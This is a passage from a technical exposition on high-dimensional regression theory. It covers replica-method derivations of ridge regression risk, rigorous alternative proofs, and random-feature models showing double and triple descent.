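Replica symmetry is the assumption that all copies are equivalent, so that Qᵢⱼ = R for every pair of different copies and Qᵢᵢ = R + Tq for every copy. The matrix I + C/T then has k − 1 eigenvalues equal to 1 + q and one equal to 1 + q + k(σ² + R)/T. For small k, its log determinant is close to

k[log(1 + q) + (σ² + R)/(T(1 + q))].

The calculation also has to account for how many coefficient vectors have the given overlaps. As with Lagrange multipliers, it adds a variable for each constraint, and by symmetry two values are enough: a for the overlap of a copy with itself and c for the overlaps between all pairs. The copies then have the weight

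exp[−(na/2T) Σᵢuᵢᵀ Σ uᵢ + (nc/2T²) Σᵢⱼuᵢᵀ Σ uⱼ − (nλ/2T) Σᵢ‖bᵢ‖²], with uᵢ = bᵢ − β.

(A Σ with a subscript is a sum, and one without is the covariance matrix.) Only the middle term couples different copies. The identity exp(½‖v‖²) = E exp(gᵀv), where g is a standard normal vector, removes this coupling. Once g is fixed, each copy separately follows a Gibbs distribution with energy n times

(a/2)(b − β)ᵀΣ(b − β) − √(c/n) gᵀΣ^{1/2}(b − β) + (λ/2)‖b‖².

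Completing the square turns this into ridge regression with penalty λ/a on the noisy measurements Σ^{1/2}β + (√c/a)g/√n. This is the equivalent sequence model from the section on correlated features, and here it follows from the calculation without a separate argument.

The whole exponent is now proportional to n and, for small k, to k. With D = aΣ + λI, the factor multiplying nk is, up to a constant,

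−½[log(1 + q) + (σ² + R)/(T(1 + q))] + (1/2T)[a(R + Tq) − cq] − (1/2n) log det D + (1/2T)[(c/n)Tr(ΣD⁻¹) + λ²βᵀD⁻¹β − λ‖β‖²].

For large n, the integral depends only on the point where this function is stationary, called the saddle point. Setting the four derivatives to zero gives

- from R: a = 1/(1 + q);
- from q: c = (σ² + R)/(1 + q)²;
- from c: q = Tr(ΣD⁻¹)/n;
- from a: R = λ²βᵀD⁻¹ΣD⁻¹β + (c/n)Tr(ΣD⁻¹ΣD⁻¹).

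The temperature cancels from all four. Now let κ = λ/a = λ(1 + q). The third equation becomes λ = κ(1 − df1/n), which is the effective-ridge equation. The fourth becomes

R = κ²βᵀΣ(Σ + κI)⁻²β + (σ² + R)df2/n.

The noise level of the equivalent problem is σ² + R, the total error on a new label. Solving for R gives the sum of the general bias and variance.

Loureiro and colleagues write V for q and λ/V̂ for κ. Their ridge equations have no label noise, so σ² has to be added to the error, which is ρ + q − 2m in their notation.

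The saddle point also gives the training error. Since a training residual is 1/(1 + q) times the error on a held-out sample, c is the mean squared training residual. The minimum of the ridge criterion (1/n)‖y − Xb‖² + λ‖b‖² tends to

λ[σ²/κ + βᵀΣ(Σ + κI)⁻¹β].

For Σ = I, γ = 2, r² = 5 and σ² = 1, the best penalty is λ = 0.4. The equations give κ = 1.64 and R = 3.11. The squared error is 4.11 on a new label but 0.24 on the training labels. The minimum of the criterion is 1.00, so the penalty term accounts for the other 0.76.

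### The steps without a proof

The method computes E Zᵏ for whole numbers k and then treats the result as valid for k near zero. But the values at whole numbers don't determine a function between them. Adding a multiple of sin(πk) changes none of those values but changes the slope at k = 0, which is the quantity being computed. Also, the number of pairs of copies, k(k − 1)/2, is negative for k between 0 and 1, so the saddle point need not be a maximum. The usual justification for evaluating an integral at a single point requires a maximum.

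The order of the limits is another gap. The identity for log Z requires k to go to zero at fixed n before n grows. The saddle-point step instead lets n grow first, while k is still a whole number. For a general loss, the derivation must also exchange the limit T → 0 with these.

Replica symmetry is also an assumption, but convexity makes it safe here. A convex loss has a single valley, so two draws from the Gibbs distribution land in the same region and have nearly the same overlap each time. For ridge regression, the variance of the Gibbs distribution is at most T/(nλ) in any direction, so when λ is fixed and positive, the overlaps differ from their averages by only about 1/√n. A non-convex loss can have many valleys, with copies in the same valley overlapping more than copies in different ones. A single number R can't describe such overlaps, so physicists use more complicated patterns,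 called replica symmetry breaking.

Convexity doesn't justify the continuation to k = 0 or the exchange of limits. Confidence in the result therefore comes from proofs that avoid replicas.

### Proofs by other routes

Random matrix theory proves the same equations for ridge regression, and the version by Cheng and Montanari bounds the relative error explicitly.

Gaussian comparison inequalities provide a proof that also covers other losses. Let w = Σ^{1/2}(b − β) and X = GΣ^{1/2}, where G has independent standard normal entries. The squared loss can be written as a maximum over a vector u:

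½‖ε − Gw‖² = max over u of [uᵀ(ε − Gw) − ½‖u‖²].

Fitting the model is now a minimisation over b and a maximisation over u, and the random matrix appears only in uᵀGw. Gordon's inequality relates this problem to a simpler one that replaces uᵀGw with ‖w‖gᵀu + ‖u‖hᵀw, where g and h are random vectors with n and p standard normal entries. Because the original problem is convex in b and concave in u, the comparison holds in both directions, so the two problems have the same limiting value. In the simpler problem, the best u points along ε − ‖w‖g, whose squared length is close to n(σ² + ‖w‖²). Since ‖w‖² is the excess risk, σ² + ‖w‖² is again the noise variance plus the excess risk.

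Loureiro and colleagues use this approach to prove the replica result for Gaussian features and a broad class of convex losses with a ridge penalty. They also show that the equations have a unique solution, so there is only one saddle point.

A third kind of proof studies an algorithm, approximate message passing. For Σ = I, it keeps an estimate b and a corrected residual z, both starting at zero, and repeats two steps:

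z ← y − Xb + (df1/n)z, then b ← (b + Xᵀz/n)/(1 + κ).

If the steps converge, their limit b is the ridge solution with λ = κ(1 − df1/n), as substitution shows. The term (df1/n)z corrects for the dependence between X and the current b. With this correction, b + Xᵀz/n behaves like β plus Gaussian noise of variance (σ² + R)/n per coefficient, where R is the risk of the current b. Putting this R into the right-hand side of the replica equation for R therefore gives the risk after the next round. In the example with λ = 0.4, the predicted risks are 5, 3.65, 3.26, 3.15 and 3.12, approaching 3.11. Bayati and Montanari proved around 2011 that the errors follow such a recursion, and used this to find the risk of the lasso.

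Mozeika and colleagues show that for least squares with p below n and Gaussian data, the estimator's exact distribution at finite size is a multivariate Student's t with n + 1 − p degrees of freedom. Earlier replica work had suggested a Gaussian distribution, which is correct in the limit for any fixed number of coefficients. Mozeika and colleagues also show that the mean squared training residual averages σ²(1 − p/n). The replica equations agree, since σ² + R = σ²/(1 − γ) and 1 + q = 1/(1 − γ) give c = σ²(1 − γ).

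### Replicas for the entries of an inverse matrix

A variant of the method applies replicas to a matrix instead of a partition function. Ridge regression involves inverses such as (XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹, which are hard to average directly because the random entries are inside the inverse. A Gaussian integral moves them into an exponent. For a positive definite M of size d × d,

(M⁻¹)ᵢⱼ = lim ∫ ηᵢ¹ηⱼ¹ exp(−½ Σₐ ηᵃᵀMηᵃ) dη¹…dηᵏ as k → 0,

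where η¹, …, ηᵏ are k copies of a d-dimensional vector. A Gaussian vector with density proportional to exp(−½ηᵀMη) has covariance M⁻¹, but computing the covariance normally requires dividing by a normalising constant that also depends on M. With k copies and no division, the integral equals (M⁻¹)ᵢⱼ times ((2π)ᵈ/det M)^(k/2), and this extra factor tends to 1 as k → 0.

d'Ascoli, Refinetti and colleagues (2020), in *Double Trouble in Double Descent*, apply this to a random-feature model, which is regression on the outputs of a one-layer network with fixed random weights. They first replace the nonlinear features with Gaussian ones that have an extra noise term, and then write each part of the error as a trace of random matrices. After the step above, the label noise, the network weights and the inputs all appear in Gaussian integrals, so one calculation averages over all three. The remaining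 variables are again overlaps between copies.

The method also gives the average product of the predictions of two networks that share training data but have different random weights, which is needed to split the variance by source. The theoretical values agreed closely with numerical estimates at input dimension 200. d'Ascoli and colleagues described a rigorous proof of their computation as an open problem, although Mei and Montanari had already derived the terms for a single network by other means.

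### Diagrams and the S-transform

Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression*, obtain the formulas without replicas, by expanding the inverse in a series and averaging each term. For ridge regression the series begins

λ(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹ = I − Σ̂/λ + Σ̂²/λ² − …

With Gaussian features, the average of Σ̂ is Σ and the average of Σ̂² is

Σ² + (Tr(Σ)/n)Σ + Σ²/n.

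The three terms correspond to the three ways of pairing the four factors in XᵀXXᵀX. If each pair is drawn as an arc above the product, the arcs cross only for the last term. The second term also has a factor 1/n, but its trace is of order p, so it stays the same size in the proportional limit while the last term vanishes. At every order, only diagrams without crossings survive in this limit.

The surviving diagrams contain arcs nested inside arcs, with another copy of the full series under each arc. The sum therefore satisfies a self-consistent equation, whose solution is κ(Σ + κI)⁻¹. The terms above match this expression to second order in 1/λ, with κ ≈ λ + Tr(Σ)/n. Physicists call replacing λ with κ renormalisation, because κ absorbs the effect of the random fluctuations in Σ̂, much as a renormalised mass in field theory absorbs the fluctuations of a field.

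Atanasov and colleagues draw their diagrams for randomly rotated matrices, which makes the result more general. They write Σ̂ = Σ^{1/2}WΣ^{1/2} and treat W as multiplicative noise on the true covariance. The effective ridge κ is then λ times the S-transform of W, a function from free probability. The S-transform of a product of independent, randomly rotated matrices is the product of their S-transforms. For Gaussian data, the S-transform of W is n/(n − df1), which gives the usual equation for κ. If W is a projection onto n random directions out of p, its S-transform is (p − df1)/(n − df1). Both become infinite at df1 = n, so the minimum-norm interpolator has the same effective ridge κ(0) in both cases.

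The results of earlier replica calculations follow from the properties of the S-transform in a few lines of algebra. Atanasov and colleagues also use the S-transform to split the variance of random-feature models by source. *Risk and cross validation in ridge regression with correlated samples* (2024) adapts the diagrams to dependent samples and to products of two inverses, which appear in the bias and variance.

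### What the early physics papers had found

The diagrams are as old as the replica solution. According to Sollich, Hertz, Krogh and Thorbergsson used a diagrammatic expansion in 1989, while Opper in 1989 and Kinzel and Opper in 1991 used replicas. All of them computed the average response function, which for uncorrelated features is the quantity q. Krogh and Hertz's 1992 paper expressed the error through it. In the notation used here, their formula is

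R = σ²q + λ(σ² − λr²/γ) dq/dλ.

The second term vanishes at the best penalty, λ = σ²γ/r², leaving R = σ²q. Krogh and Hertz had already explained in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization* why a penalty on the squared weights helps a linear network.

In their 1990 analysis of gradient descent, Krogh and Hertz found that training has a relaxation time proportional to 1/(1 − √(n/p))², the inverse of the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of XᵀX/p in the limit. Raising n/p from 0.5 to 0.9 makes learning about 33 times slower. At n = p, if there is no noise, the error falls as the inverse square root of the training time instead of exponentially. Physicists call this behaviour near a phase transition critical slowing down.

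In 1994, Sollich found q more simply by adding one training example at a time and tracking the change in the inverse matrix. For large n and p, a differential equation describes these changes, and its solution is the known formula. For correlated inputs, Sollich obtained an implicit equation for q that is equivalent to the effective-ridge equation.

### Kernels, random features and other losses

Physicists later applied the replica method to models closer to practice. Kernel regression is ridge regression on a large or infinite set of functions of the input, and the kernel's eigenvalues act as the feature variances. *Simplified derivations for high-dimensional convex learning problems* (2024) credits Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan with the first replica computation of kernel regression's error for general kernels. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression* (2021), Canatar,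 Bordelon and Pehlevan use the method when test and training inputs come from different distributions.

These features are not Gaussian, since they may all be functions of a few input variables. The calculation treats each copy's prediction error as Gaussian because it is a sum of many uncorrelated terms. The justification given for this approximation is its close match with simulations. In a typical application, *What Can Be Learnt With Wide Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2022) uses the replica equations to argue that kernel regression learns only the components of the target whose eigenvalues are above the effective ridge.

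*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) still calls the replica method heuristic, which is accurate, but the kernel equations have been proved for Gaussian features. Loureiro and colleagues recover these equations from their theorem for a finite number of features, and Cheng and Montanari's result also allows infinitely many. For a real kernel, the Gaussian approximation is the main step that remains heuristic.

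Gerace and colleagues carried out the replica calculation for random features in *Generalisation error in learning with random features and the hidden manifold model* (2020). They conjectured that their formula is exact, found that it agreed well with simulations even at fairly small dimensions, and checked that it reproduces the rigorous result for ridge regression with Gaussian weights.

Their formula also covers losses other than squared error, where replicas have the clearest advantage. Suppose the loss on a sample is ℓ(y, z), where z is the fitted prediction, and let z₀ be the prediction for that sample from a model trained without it. As T → 0, the replica calculation finds that z minimises

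ℓ(y, z) + (z − z₀)²/(2q).

For the loss ½(y − z)², this gives y − z = (y − z₀)/(1 + q), the relation between training and held-out errors in ridge regression. For the logistic loss, which is common in classification, the minimum has no closed form but is easy to find numerically, and the full problem still reduces to a few equations in a few scalar unknowns. Random matrix methods that start from an explicit inverse can't treat this case directly, because the logistic estimator can't be written in terms of one.

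Loureiro and colleagues show that when the labels are noiseless and given by the sign of a linear function, the classification error depends only on ϱ, the correlation between the true and fitted linear functions on new inputs. The error equals arccos(ϱ)/π, so a correlation of 0.8 gives an error of about 20%.

Changing the loss can also remove the peak at n = p. According to Loog and colleagues, Vallet and colleagues trained the classifiers in their 1989 simulations by minimum-norm regression on the labels. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) cites early theory showing no peak for the perceptron of optimal stability, a linear classifier that keeps the training points as far as possible from its decision boundary. It also cites a later analysis by Opper that finds no peak for the closely related support vector machine.

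For ridge regression, random matrix theory is the stronger method. It applies directly to many non-Gaussian features and, unlike a replica calculation, it bounds the formula's error at finite n. The main theorem of Loureiro and colleagues covers general convex losses and includes guarantees at finite n, but it assumes Gaussian features.

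## Random-feature models: exact risk when the features come from a random network

In linear regression, adding a parameter also adds an input variable, which changes the prediction problem as well as the model. Bach therefore argues that most risk curves for linear regression aren't really double descent curves.

A random-feature model separates the number of parameters p from the input dimension d. The inputs x have d coordinates and the label depends only on x and noise, whatever the value of p. From each input, the model computes p features

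fⱼ = φ(wⱼᵀx/√d), for j = 1, …, p.

The weight vectors wⱼ are random and stay fixed, and the activation φ is a nonlinear function such as the ReLU, φ(u) = max(u, 0). The prediction is Σⱼaⱼfⱼ, and ridge regression finds the coefficients aⱼ. This is a two-layer neural network in which only the second layer is trained. Rahimi and Recht proposed random features in 2007 as a way to approximate kernel methods with less computation.

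### Networks whose weights barely move

Random features also describe some networks in which every layer learns. Let f(x; θ) be the prediction of a network with weights θ, and θ₀ the random weights at the start of training. If training changes the weights only slightly, then

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)ᵀ(θ − θ₀),

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. Training is then linear regression on the features ∇f(x; θ₀), which are random because θ₀ is. This is called lazy training. It can occur in very wide networks because many small changes add up. If the output is a sum over N hidden units divided by √N, changing each weight by about 1/√N is enough to change the output by an amount of order 1.

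The derivatives with respect to the second-layer weights are proportional to φ(wⱼᵀx/√d), so the basic random-feature model uses only that part of the gradient. The first-layer derivatives give the remaining features, which produce an additional peak in the risk.

In lazy training, the hidden layers' features stay the same instead of adapting to the labels, so there is no feature learning. The exact formulas below therefore describe a network with a frozen first layer, and they apply to a fully trained network only to the extent that its features hardly change.

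### Random projections of one fixed problem

The simplest random features are linear. Bach replaces each input x by Sᵀx, where S is a d × p matrix of independent random entries, and computes the minimum-norm solution on the p projections. The input covariance Σ and the coefficient vector β are fixed, so varying p changes only the model.

Let κ_p be the effective ridge at which df1(κ_p) = p. The best linear predictor from p projections still misses a part of the signal with variance

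M_p = κ_pβᵀΣ(Σ + κ_pI)⁻¹β.

The projections tell the analyst nothing about this part, so it acts as extra label noise, like the hidden features in the misspecified model. For p < n, the least-squares formula with noise variance σ² + M_p then gives a risk of M_p + (σ² + M_p)p/(n − p), which splits into

bias M_p/(1 − p/n) and variance σ²p/(n − p).

For p > n and d > n, Bach finds that the bias is the minimum-norm bias on the original inputs plus M_n·n/(p − n), and the variance is the minimum-norm variance plus σ²n/(p − n). Both extra terms vanish as p grows, so the model behaves increasingly like the minimum-norm interpolator on the original inputs.

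Bach plots an example with n = 200, d = 400, a null risk of 1 and σ² = 1/4. For the values below, the eigenvalues of Σ are proportional to 1/k for k = 1, …, 400, as in his experiments, and β has no preferred direction.

| Projections p | Bias | Variance | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.77 |
| 60 | 0.66 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.96 |
| 180 | 2.17 | 2.25 | 4.42 |
| 220 | 2.09 | 2.83 | 4.92 |
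| 400 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| 800 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| very many | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.52 |

The bias is U-shaped below the threshold. It falls at first because each projection captures more of the signal. From about p = 60 it rises because the model fits the missed signal as if it were noise, which adds more and more error. Both the bias and the variance become infinite at p = n. Below the threshold, the risk is lowest near p = 40, where it is 0.74. Beyond about p = 600, the risk is lower than 0.74. The result is a complete double descent curve for a single problem, with its minimum at the overparameterised end.

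The U shape depends on unequal eigenvalues. If Σ were a multiple of the identity in this example, the bias below the threshold would be (1 − p/400)/(1 − p/200), which always increases with p. Bach's simulations, averaged over repeated draws of the data and the projections, closely match the formulas in both cases.

However large p is, only d linear projections of the input are independent, so a model that uses them as features can't fit arbitrary labels when there are more samples than input dimensions (n > d). Interpolating in that case requires a nonlinear activation.

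### Replacing the nonlinearity with noise

For inputs with independent standard normal coordinates, each wⱼᵀx/√d is close to a standard normal variable G. The activation splits into a constant, a linear part and a remainder,

φ(u) = μ₀ + μ₁u + φ⋆(u), with μ₀ = E φ(G) and μ₁ = E Gφ(G).

The remainder φ⋆ has mean zero, is uncorrelated with u, and has variance μ⋆² = E φ(G)² − μ₀² − μ₁². For the ReLU, μ₀ = 0.399, μ₁ = 0.5 and μ⋆² = 0.091.

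Gaussian equivalence is the statement that the risk stays the same in the limit if independent noise replaces the remainder:

fⱼ → μ₀ + μ₁wⱼᵀx/√d + μ⋆zⱼ,

where the zⱼ are independent standard normal variables, drawn afresh for each input. d'Ascoli, Sagun and Biroli (2020), in *Triple descent and the Two Kinds of Overfitting*, use this form for activations with μ₀ = 0. It may look surprising, because φ⋆(u) is a deterministic function of u. But a linear model can use the remainders only through their correlations with the label and with one another, and those correlations are very weak.

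If two ReLU features have weight vectors with correlation ρ = w₁ᵀw₂/d, their covariance over random inputs is ρ/4 + ρ²/(4π) plus smaller terms. The first term comes from the linear parts of the features and the second from the remainders. With d = 100, ρ is typically about 0.1, so the linear parts contribute about 0.025 and the remainders only about 0.0008.

Small entries can still matter in a large matrix. The linear parts contribute random covariances of order 1/√d, and a p × p matrix of such entries has eigenvalues of order 1 when p is proportional to d. The remainders contribute entries of order 1/d, whose fluctuations change the eigenvalues by only about 1/√d and whose common average affects just one eigenvalue. In the limit, each remainder therefore contributes only its variance μ⋆².

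With the weights held fixed, the features therefore behave like Gaussian variables with covariance μ₁²WWᵀ/d + μ⋆²I, where the rows of W are the weight vectors. This covariance has the same form as in the model where many features are noisy readings of a few hidden variables. Here the d inputs are the hidden variables and the nonlinear remainders are the noise. The main difference is that d now grows with n.

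### The limiting risk

Mei and Montanari (2020), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, proved the first complete formula for the risk of this model. They draw inputs and weight vectors uniformly from a sphere of radius √d and let n, p and d grow with p/d and n/d fixed. The target function may have a linear part βᵀx with ‖β‖² = r² and a random nonlinear part with variance F². For every λ > 0, the risk tends to

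r²B + (σ² + F²)V + F²,

where B and V are explicit functions of p/d, n/d, the penalty and the activation. The nonlinear part of the target raises the noise level from σ² to σ² + F², and the model doesn't learn any of it.

Mei and Montanari illustrate this with three targets: x₁ with label noise of variance 0.5, and x₁ + (x₁² − 1)/2 and x₁ + x₁x₂/√2 with no label noise. In each, the linear part has variance 1 and the rest has variance 0.5. The formula predicts the same expected squared error on a new label for all three, and ReLU simulations with n = 300 and d = 100 match this prediction.

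Their expressions for B and V are ratios of long polynomials. Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, found a much shorter form for Gaussian inputs, a linear target and an activation with μ₀ = 0. Let F be the n × p matrix of features (no longer a variance), and let

K = FFᵀ/p + νI, with ν = λn/p.

The formula needs two traces, τ₁ = Tr(K⁻¹)/n and τ₂ = Tr((XXᵀ/d)K⁻¹)/n. In the limit they satisfy

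μ₁²τ₁τ₂(1 − ντ₁) = (p/n)[μ₁²τ₁τ₂ − (d/n)(τ₁ − τ₂)] = (d/n)(τ₁ − τ₂)(μ⋆²τ₁ + μ₁²τ₂).

With primes for derivatives with respect to ν, the total risk for r² = 1 is

R = −τ₂′/τ₁² + σ²(−τ₁′/τ₁² − 1).

For other signal strengths, the first term is multiplied by r².

Generalised cross-validation explains the formula. It estimates the mean squared held-out error as yᵀK⁻²y/(nτ₁²). The average of yyᵀ over the noise and the direction of β is XXᵀ/d + σ²I. The derivative of K⁻¹ with respect to ν is −K⁻², so the average of yᵀK⁻²y/n is −τ₂′ − σ²τ₁′. Dividing by τ₁² and subtracting the noise variance σ² gives R.

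Applying the effective-ridge argument twice also gives the equations. The first application averages over the random weights with the inputs fixed, and the second averages over the inputs.

For the ReLU with its constant removed, d = 100, n = p = 300 and λ = 0.01, the solution is τ₁ = 23.4 and τ₂ = 4.58, with derivatives τ₁′ = −1376 and τ₂′ = −205. Since τ₁² = 548, the risk is 0.37 + 1.51σ².

The sources use clashing symbols for these quantities.

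| Quantity | Mei and Montanari | Adlam and Pennington | d'Ascoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features p | N | n₁ | P |
| Samples n | n | m | N |
| Input dimension d | d | n₀ | D |
| Linear part μ₁² | μ₁² | ζ | ζ |
| Remainder μ⋆² | μ⋆² | η − ζ | η − ζ |
| Penalty | λ, equal to λd/p here | γ, equal to λn/p here | γ, equal to λd/p here |

Mei and Montanari also use ζ, but for the ratio μ₁/μ⋆.

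### The risk without a penalty

As λ falls to zero, the equations have a simple solution. Let u(a) be the number between 0 and 1 that satisfies

(1 − u)(1 + μ⋆²/(μ₁²u)) = a.

The best linear predictor from p random features misses a share u(p/d) of the signal. Below the threshold, the missed signal acts as label noise, exactly as with random projections, and

R = [r²u(p/d) + σ²p/n]/(1 − p/n) for p < n.

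Above the threshold, write u for u(n/d) and let b = (d/n)(1 − u)². Then

R = (r²u² + σ²b)/(1 − b) + (r²u + σ²)n/(p − n) for p > n.

The first term is the risk of a very wide network, and the second is the extra risk from having only p features. *The Neural Tangent Kernel in High Dimensions* (Adlam and Pennington, 2020) gives an equivalent closed form, but in its definition of χ, the 4ωη under the square root is a misprint for ωη.

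For ReLU features with d = 100, n = 300 and r² = 1, the formulas give these risks.

| Features p | No label noise | σ² = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| 150 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| 270 | 1.63 | 3.43 |
| 330 | 1.48 | 3.54 |
| 600 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| 1,200 | 0.076 | 0.21 |
| 3,000 | 0.044 | 0.13 |
| very many | 0.028 | 0.092 |

In both columns the risk is U-shaped below p = n, infinite at p = n, and lowest for very wide networks. Mei and Montanari describe the random-features model as the first natural, solvable model in which the best prediction requires large overparameterisation without any specially chosen misspecification. They prove that both the bias and the variance fall steadily with p once p exceeds n. In linear regression with uncorrelated features, the bias rises in that range.

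The noise-free column has a peak because the random features always miss part of the signal, and the missed part acts as noise. This peak doesn't occur in a correctly specified linear model. With the inputs and weights held fixed, all of this error counts as bias, but the divergence counts as variance if the decomposition also averages over them.

A ridge penalty removes the divergence. In the worked example, λ = 0.01 lowers the risk at p = n from infinity to 0.37 without label noise and to 0.68 with σ² = 0.2. Mei and Montanari's plots show that the risk falls steadily as p grows if the best penalty is used at each width. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) suggests that standard training practices, such as early stopping, may similarly explain why scaling studies of language models and vision transformers generally don't show double descent.

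### The critical signal-to-noise ratio

Very wide networks show why a zero penalty can be best. As p grows with the inputs fixed, FFᵀ/p approaches μ₁²XXᵀ/d + μ⋆²I. As with many noisy readings of a few hidden variables, the added diagonal acts as a penalty, and the network makes the same predictions as ridge regression on the original d inputs with penalty

(d/n)μ⋆²/μ₁².

For uncorrelated inputs, the best penalty is (d/n)σ²/r². The activation's implicit penalty equals this value when the SNR is μ₁²/μ⋆², and Mei and Montanari's formula for the critical SNR simplifies to the same ratio. At a higher SNR, the activation already shrinks the fit too much, so the best penalty λ ≥ 0 is zero and the best very wide network is an interpolator. At a lower SNR, the best explicit penalty is positive and equals ν = μ₁²σ²/r² − μ⋆².

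The critical SNR is about 2.75 for the ReLU. It is higher for activations that are closer to linear, because their built-in penalty is smaller. Mei and Montanari write that zero penalty is optimal above the critical SNR, but a misprint reverses the displayed inequalities in their December 2020 preprint. Baek, Berchuck and Mukherjee restate the result with the correct inequalities in *Asymptotics of Bayesian Uncertainty Estimation in Random Features Regression* (2023).

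The theorem compares very wide networks only with narrower random-feature models, so it shows that interpolation can be the best choice within this class, but not that the nonlinear features are useful. When the target is linear, an analyst could regress on the inputs directly. In the example with σ² = 0.2, the very wide interpolator has a risk of 0.092, compared with 0.100 for ordinary least squares on the 100 inputs and 0.087 for ridge regression on the inputs with the best penalty. Without label noise, least squares on the inputs has no error, while the very wide network still has a risk of 0.028.

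Adlam and Pennington also calculate how quickly the risk of a very wide network falls with more data. With label noise, the risk is close to σ²d/n when n is much larger than d. Without noise, it is close to r²(μ⋆²/μ₁²)²(d/n)², so doubling the data divides the risk by about four.

### What "infinitely wide" means here

In Mei and Montanari's theorem, n, p and d first grow in proportion, and then p/d goes to infinity. A "very wide" network therefore has p much larger than n and d, which are also large, rather than infinitely many units and a small, fixed number of inputs.

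At fixed d, a network of infinite width becomes kernel ridge regression, which can learn nonlinear functions from enough data. In the proportional limit, the network learns only the linear part of the target, even when p/d is huge. Mei and Montanari cite earlier work showing that this restriction comes from both the width p and the sample size n. Random features can't learn quadratic functions while p is well below d², even with unlimited data, and a network of infinite width can't learn them while n is well below d². With d = 100, p and n would both have to be around 10,000 or more.

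If n/d goes to infinity instead, with p/d fixed, the error that remains without a penalty is r²u(p/d). With as many ReLU features as input dimensions, the model misses 45% of a linear signal, and with ten times as many it misses about 4%.

Mei and Montanari prove their formula for a fixed penalty λ > 0 as n, p and d grow, and then let λ fall to zero. For the minimum-norm interpolator, λ goes to zero first, while n, p and d are still finite. Mei and Montanari conjecture that the two orders of limits give the same risk but do not prove it, so strictly speaking their optimality result is about near-interpolators.

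Baek and colleagues found a case where the order of the limits has a visible effect. They treat the coefficients as random and study the Bayesian predictive variance. When λ goes to zero after the other limits, this variance, minus the label noise, tends to r²u(p/d) for p < n and r²u(n/d) for p > n. This limit has no peak at p = n, although the true risk does. But in finite-size simulations, the predictive variance is numerically unstable at p = n when λ is very small. They conclude that the smooth limit has no practical meaning for any finite network at the threshold.

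The Bayesian variance can also be misleading far from the threshold. In the noise-free ReLU example with very many features, it is 0.145, about five times the true risk of 0.028. The two agree in the infinite-width limit if the SNR is below the critical value and the penalty is optimal.

### More than two descents

Lazy training of a whole network produces more features than the basic model has. A network with N hidden units and one output has N second-layer weights and Nd first-layer weights, so p = N(d + 1). The neural tangent kernel is the inner product of the gradients at two inputs. Adlam and Pennington split it into a part from each layer.

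The first layer's kernel matrix has rank at most Nd, so a transition is likely when the total number of parameters, p, is near n. The second layer's kernel matrix has rank at most N, which suggests another transition at N = n, where the network has on the order of n² parameters if d is proportional to n. The risk can therefore peak near p = n, fall, rise again around N = n and fall once more, a pattern called triple descent.

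The rise at N = n is usually a low bump. When N is proportional to n, the first-layer kernel is asymptotically equivalent to

s²[(η′ − μ₁²)I + μ₁²XXᵀ/d],

where s² is the initial variance of the second-layer weights and η′ = E φ′(G)². The multiple of the identity works like a ridge penalty on the second-layer features. For the ReLU it is s²/4, or about 0.03 at s² = 1/8. As s² decreases, this penalty weakens and the bump grows into the sharp peak of the basic random-feature model.

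Adlam and Pennington's exact formula covers only widths proportional to n, so they checked the complete curve by simulation. In one experiment with n = 24,000 and d = 3,000, the risk peaked near p = n, at about 8 hidden units, and had a bump near 24,000 hidden units, where the network has about 72 million parameters. They also trained ReLU networks by gradient descent with n = 6,000 and d = 750, and again found both the peak and the bump. The trained networks deviated from the kernel prediction at smaller widths, where training changes the features, and the gap shrank as the width grew. The lowest risk was often at infinite width, but in an experiment with strong label noise it lay between the peak and the bump.

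A different triple descent can appear when the number of samples varies. d'Ascoli and colleagues studied random-feature models with noisy labels and more features than input dimensions, such as p = 10d. As n grows, the risk can peak at both n = d and n = p. The peak at n = d is what remains of the peak in ordinary regression on the inputs. The nonlinear remainder acts as a penalty that keeps this peak finite, and the peak is clearly visible only when the noise is strong and the activation is nearly linear.

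For the tanh activation, about 92% of E φ(G)² comes from the linear part, and the formula for very wide networks gives a variance of roughly 0.6σ² at n = d/2, 1.25σ² at n = d and 0.75σ² at n = 2d. For the ReLU, the corresponding variances are roughly 0.27σ², 0.44σ² and 0.42σ², so the peak near n = d almost disappears.

The two peaks also respond differently to regularisation. d'Ascoli and colleagues calculated that a larger penalty, or averaging the predictions of ten models with different random weights, greatly reduced the peak at n = p but hardly affected the one at n = d. They saw similar behaviour in fully trained three-layer networks with Gaussian inputs. The peak at n = d appeared early in training, while the peak near the number of parameters formed much later, because gradient descent is slow to fit directions with very small eigenvalues.

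## Splitting the variance into label noise, initialisation and data sampling

If the decomposition holds the training inputs and random weights fixed, the bias of a random-feature model diverges at p = n. Adlam and Pennington find this hard to reconcile with the usual idea of bias as error that comes from a model's wrong assumptions and should shrink as the model becomes more flexible.

They therefore average over the inputs and weights as well. If f̂(x) is the prediction at x, the bias becomes the squared error of the average prediction,

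B = Eₓ(E f̂(x) − βᵀx)².

The model is rotationally symmetric, so the average prediction is a shrunken copy of the true function, (1 − u)βᵀx, and the bias term is B = r²u². As λ falls to zero, u approaches u(p/d) below the threshold and u(n/d) above it, where u(a) is the function given earlier for the share of the signal that random features miss. In the ReLU example with d = 100, n = 300 and r² = 1, B falls from 0.20 at p = 100 to 0.021 at p = 300 and then stays constant. Adlam and Pennington prove that without a penalty this bias never rises with width, so the peak consists entirely of variance.

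### A decomposition in sequence

Three things vary between repetitions of the experiment: the label noise ε, the training inputs X and the first-layer weights. In lazy training the weights are the network's random initial values, so their contribution is called initialisation variance. d'Ascoli and colleagues remove these sources one at a time and split the risk into four parts:

- noise variance, Eₓ E_{X,P} Var_ε[f̂(x)];
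- initialisation variance, Eₓ E_X Var_P[E_ε f̂(x)];
- sampling variance, Eₓ Var_X[E_{P,ε} f̂(x)];
- bias, the B defined above.

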